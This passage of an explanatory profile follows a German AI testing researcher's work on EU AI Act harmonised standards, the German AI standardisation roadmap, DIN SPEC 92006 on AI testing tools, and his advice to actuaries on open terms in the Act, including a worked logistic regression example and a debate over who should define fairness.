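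Fink and colleagues do not cite the Stuttgart critics or the Graz team, but their method addresses some of the same complaints. Its decision records follow the stages of development, which is close to what Brajovic and colleagues wanted. Links between documents reduce repetition, and the guiding questions offer some of the help that the Graz team found lacking. The amount of work remains a problem, though Fink and colleagues see room to reduce it, for instance by having companies settle recurring questions once for all projects. The method also helps developers more than outside assessors, who would still have to work through the catalog, but with far better documents than the Graz team had for *RIOT*.

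## His part in standards and his writing on the EU AI Act

The AI Assessment Catalog leaves choices such as the definition of fairness to the bank. A technical standard could settle more of them in advance. Poretschkin has helped plan and write standards at DIN, the German standards institute, since at least 2022. He has also written about how companies can apply the EU AI Act while many of the standards for it are still missing.

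### How a standard gets legal effect

The AI Act describes most duties for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission first asks European standards organisations for standards on particular legal requirements. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Once they have published a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

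The citation gives the standard its legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission explains, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a cited standard set out how banks should check whether their training data resembles their loan applicants. If a bank had done this check properly, an authority with doubts would have to show that the data was inadequate. The bank could also use another method, but it would then have to justify that method without the presumption.

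According to Hallensleben (2025), JTC 21 has about 200 experts in five working groups. They come from industry, academia and civil society and join through national standards bodies such as DIN. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the standards.

Work on the standards is far behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

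In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life insurance, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate will apply from 2 August 2028.

By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in place, and the rest were still in development. It was approved in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published in July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

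EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it above all to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed, but its goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so the Commission requested a new standard.

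In his post for general readers, Poretschkin distinguished between testing how a company builds AI and testing the AI product itself. Process testing assumes that good processes lead to good systems. EN 18286 covers processes, while much of his work concerns products. A bank could fully comply with EN 18286 and still not know which measure of fairness to use.

### The German roadmap

DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a plan for the AI standards that Germany should promote at home and abroad. DKE is the German standards commission for electrical engineering and information technology. Germany's economics ministry commissioned the plan, and more than 570 experts in nine working groups contributed to this second edition. They identified 116 needs for standards and made six main recommendations.

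Poretschkin's Lamarr Institute biography describes him as the head of the working group on testing and certification, but the roadmap lists two heads, Poretschkin and Daniel Loevenich of the BSI. They reported to a high-level coordination group, which included Poretschkin's director, Stefan Wrobel. Poretschkin also belonged to the 24-member Expert Group that supported the coordination group. His role was therefore substantial, but the demands came from a group, and nobody has published a record of which ones were his.

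The group's main demand became the roadmap's first recommendation and top priority: a certification programme for trustworthy AI that works across industries. The federal government was to fund three kinds of work:

- a certification procedure that fits into the existing system for accrediting testers and certifiers,
- research on problems such as uncertainty in neural networks and how to combine the results of separate tests,
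- the time that experts need to bring the results into European and international standards.

The roadmap also proposed that the national standards organisations and the BSI manage the programme together. Both heads therefore worked for organisations that stood to benefit, since Fraunhofer IAIS does this kind of research. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when the people who know a subject best also work in it, but they are a reason to treat the recommendation as expert advocacy rather than neutral advice.

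The research on combining test results addresses a gap that the AI Assessment Catalog also has. The group gave the example of credit card fraud detection, in which a card company supplies transaction data, an AI firm's system learns rules from it, and a bank uses those rules. Contracts between the three can rarely specify the requirements for each part in enough detail. The group therefore wanted examiners to test every module and combine the results into a judgement on the whole system.

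The group also listed nine specific needs. Two concern methods for explaining a model's results. The group objected that researchers often validate these methods in a "qualitative, subjective, and circular" way, and asked for test data where the right explanation is known in advance. It also wanted guidance on turning the risks of a whole system into requirements for its AI parts, a classification of protective functions such as detecting attacks, and qualification criteria for people who test cybersecurity and privacy. Three further needs concern how standards and tests fit together: setting fixed checkpoints in a system's life, writing separate but matching standards for AI systems and for those who assess them, and involving everyone with a stake in the result.

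The ninth need, number 03-05 in the roadmap, was for criteria for the tools that testers use.

### A standard for testing tools

Need 03-05 exists because a test is reliable only if its measuring tool is accurate. If a program miscalculates the difference between two groups' approval rates, even a careful assessor will draw the wrong conclusion about fairness.

Poretschkin had already worked on this subject with Headecke, Mock and colleagues in *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a white paper on testing tools and a platform for running them. The standards project started in April 2024, according to DIN's notice about it, *Artificial Intelligence*. The project produced a DIN SPEC, a specification that a small temporary group can write faster than a full standard.

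DIN published the result in February 2026 as *DIN SPEC 92006:2026-02 Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kaharova, Komenda et al., 2026), which explicitly traces its origin to need 03-05. Poretschkin and his colleague Fabian Malms are among its 25 authors. At least three other authors had also held roles in the roadmap project, so some of the people who identified the need also helped meet it.

The specification, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has nine requirements. A testing tool must:

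- do what its users need it to do,
- give correct results,
- protect against alteration and falsification,
- protect against loss,
- admit only authorised users,
- come with documentation,
- make its results traceable,
- make its results reproducible,
- work reliably.

Three further points are recommendations: users should be able to automate the tool, configure it for different tasks and connect it to other software.

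The specification also introduces "AI testing tool cards", short profiles of individual tools. A card covers, among other things, what the tool tests, what data it needs, how much access to the model it requires and which dimensions of trustworthiness it addresses. This could help the bank from the earlier example, because some fairness tests need only the system's decisions, while others need access to the model itself, which a supplier may refuse to give.

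DIN SPEC 92006 does not cover tools for checking a system's documentation, although such checks make up much of an assessment under the AI Assessment Catalog. It also excludes tests of AI that matters for health and safety at work, and it does not specify which definition of fairness to use.

As a national specification, it also lacks the legal presumption of a harmonised standard. But it is the clearest case of a demand from Poretschkin's working group leading to a finished document. DIN lists it among the projects that put the roadmap into practice, alongside one on the fairness of AI in finance.

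He has no documented role in JTC 21, and none of his public biographies mentions a post at ISO, the international standards organisation. His working group directed several of its proposals to committees at both, but this does not make him a member of either. The Lamarr Institute says only that he helped develop "various standards", which might all be DIN documents. He could still have taken part without an obvious public record, because experts join such committees through national bodies and not by public appointment.

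### The 2025 article for actuaries

In his September 2025 article for the German Association of Actuaries, Poretschkin discusses what companies should do when the EU AI Act is in force but the technical detail is missing. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks and prices, choose the types of model and set the thresholds, so he gives them some responsibility for putting the Act into practice. He points out that they have done similar work under the EU's data protection law and its Solvency II rules for insurers. The AI Act leaves them with much more uncertainty, partly because many of its terms are open to interpretation.

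The first open term is "artificial intelligence" itself. The Act's definition depends on whether a system can infer how to produce its outputs. Poretschkin's borderline case is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI boom, which an insurer might use to predict whether a customer will become unable to work. In a simple version with two features, the predicted probability is

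$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2)}}$$

Here $x_1$ could be the customer's age and $x_2$ could be 1 for heavy manual work and 0 for office work. Suppose past cases give $b_0=-5$, $b_1=0.05$ and $b_2=1$. A 40-year-old office worker then has a predicted risk of about 5 percent, and a manual worker of the same age about 12 percent.

The computer learned the three *b* values from data, which is a reason to call the method machine learning. But people fixed the formula and often chose the features too, which is a reason to treat it as simple, rule-based data processing. The model falls under the Act only on the first reading, though the customer would get the same prediction either way. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but Poretschkin thinks their unfortunate wording left the matter unclear.

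His second example is Article 10, which requires training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The Act does not specify when data is representative enough. An insurer whose past customers were mostly office workers might have data that represents them well, but not the manual workers it hopes to insure next year. Article 10 also requires checks for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but does not name a measure of fairness. Poretschkin finds similar gaps in the rules on transparency (Article 13) and on accuracy and robustness (Article 15).

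Until the harmonised standards arrive, he suggests, companies can narrow these gaps by consulting existing international standards and guidelines from public authorities. Several of the international standards define terms such as representativeness in more detail, and a 2025 framework from the BSI covers the quality of training data. Insurers already use standards for managing information security but have less experience with technical ones, so he advises them to build up that expertise.

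Where these documents are not enough, he recommends that lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians study concrete cases together, so that they have a specific system to discuss. He sees a language problem between them, because computer scientists and statisticians judge a system by numbers, while lawyers prefer verbal descriptions and often struggle with numerical requirements.

Poretschkin had tried both approaches in 2024. With Anna Schmitz, his co-author on the AI Assessment Catalog, he published *Analyzing the baseline for harmonized standards*. By his account, it systematically analyses all international standards on data quality and what they mean for applying the AI Act. The other paper, written with Feldkamp, Kappler, Schmitz and Weiss, appeared in a German journal on digitalisation and law. It combines legal analysis and computer science to interpret Article 10's fairness requirements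 for data, using credit scoring as its case. His advice to the actuaries therefore rests on his own work, but he doesn't give them results from either paper or say which fairness measure, if any, the credit-scoring study favoured.

His complaint in the article that companies were already implementing the Act while many of the documents they needed did not exist has held up fairly well. The postponement has given companies more time, but more than a year later the standards on data quality and bias were still unfinished. In both the article and his earlier post, he treats regulation as a given, without calling for a looser or stricter law, and argues that independent testing and early preparation can build trust in AI.

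### Who may decide what is fair

The legal scholars Davis and Schmidt (2025) raise an objection that applies to his first suggestion, to rely on existing standards, though they do not mention him. They argue in *Standardised bias?* that the AI Act hands difficult questions of value, including how to assess and reduce bias, to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical.

According to Davis and Schmidt, standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions on their own, but they may wait forever for people with conflicting interests to agree, since even experts disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. A standard can also be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the many settings in which people use AI. By 2024, JTC 21 had approved two documents on data and bias, neither of them a full standard. Davis and Schmidt found that both avoided the question of what bias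 is.

This objection applies particularly to international standards because they were not written to protect EU fundamental rights. In January 2025 the Commission drafted instructions for CEN and CENELEC to seek expertise on fundamental rights and not to adopt ISO material uncritically. Poretschkin's advice to use ISO standards is still sensible for a company that needs a working definition of data quality, but such a definition does not assure the company that a court would find its treatment of customers lawful.

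There are some safeguards. The Commission reviews each harmonised standard before citing it, and authorities can still challenge a system that follows one. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. Its early involvement is encouraging, although a standard on quality management involves fewer questions about rights than one on bias will.

The openness of the standards work is also in dispute. In July 2025, after questioning the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) includes a letter from May praising the Commission's constructive engagement with the inquiry. The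 European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked for improvements.

Poretschkin's second suggestion, joint case studies, is a better answer to the objection. Lawyers can rule out measures that conflict with discrimination law, and statisticians can show how the remaining ones would affect real applicants. Because each study covers one use, it can be precise without imposing the same rule on every industry. Published studies could also give JTC 21 better evidence.

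But a case study cannot supply the missing mandate. If the law lets a bank aim for either equal approval rates or equal opportunity, the choice depends on what people think a fair lender owes its applicants. A lawyer and two scientists have no more right to make that choice for the public than a standards committee does. Poretschkin lists actuaries, IT staff, data scientists, lawyers and compliance officers as collaborators for insurers. He does not list customers, although his own working group called in 2022 for all interested parties to be involved in writing standards. He also doesn't address who should make the final decision, which is unsurprising in a short article on technical implementation.
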